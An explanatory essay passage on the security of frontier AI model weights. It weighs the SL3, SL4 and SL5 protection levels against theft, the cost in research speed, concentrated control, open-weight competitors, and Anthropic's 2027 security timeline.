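People who want much stronger security worry that a government or criminal group would use stolen weights for cyberattacks or weapons research. If the model could automate AI research, the thief could also use it to build better models, so some people think such a model needs SL5 rather than the SL4 that Anthropic recommends.

The most common objection is that isolated networks and two-person approvals slow down researchers, and a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Developers have already had to make such tradeoffs. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one type in August while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek, and Anthropic twice had to choose between its isolation project and more immediate security work. But a developer that loses its weights to a rival also loses its lead, because the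 rival gets the model without having to develop it.

Another objection is that strict security leaves a few companies, and perhaps the governments they work with, in control of the most powerful technology. Outside researchers would learn less about these models, and the executives who control them could use them in ways nobody else could see. This is a good reason to protect models against misuse by their owners as well as theft. Anthropic's recommendation that even a chief executive shouldn't be able to get around the rules on internal use would help, but the company hasn't promised to adopt it unilaterally.

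Some people also doubt that a closed model is worth protecting when a nearly equal one is free to download. The EU code partly reflects this view by exempting a model from its security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

The value of stealing a closed model depends partly on how far it is ahead of open models. If the best open model will catch up in 12 months, a thief who steals the closed model on the first day gains a year's advantage, but one who needs nine months to get the file out gains only three months. Defenses that only delay a theft are therefore more valuable than they seem. But if the model can speed up AI research, even three months might be enough for the thief to build something better, so the existence of capable open models is a much weaker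 argument against securing the most advanced systems.

SL3 seems a reasonable minimum for today's leading models. They are valuable enough to attract criminals and dishonest employees, and developers already use most of the SL3 measures in part. A promise that covers hackers but not the engineers with the most access is too narrow. SL4 is much more expensive, but it makes sense to require it before a model can automate AI research.

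A developer that waits for tests to show that a model is dangerous enough to need SL4 security will probably have to run that model for months with weaker protection, because new buildings, hardware and isolated networks take longer to set up than a model takes to improve. Anthropic thinks it is plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but its deadline for a "strong majority" of its planned security improvements is July 1, 2027.
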